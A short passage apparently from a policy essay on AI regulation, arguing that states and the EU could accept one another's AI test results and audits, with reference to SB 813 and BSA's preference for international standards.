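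If governments accept one another's test results, they can get much of the benefit without either. SB 813 moves toward this by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits and reports that companies prepared for similar requirements. BSA would have preferred the state to adopt international standards outright.

States that agreed to accept each other's test results could still decide for themselves how to respond to a dangerous result. But they would have to trust testers approved by other states, and a state that doubted those testers could insist on its own tests. The agreement could also include the EU, whose rules American developers will have to follow whatever Congress does about state laws.
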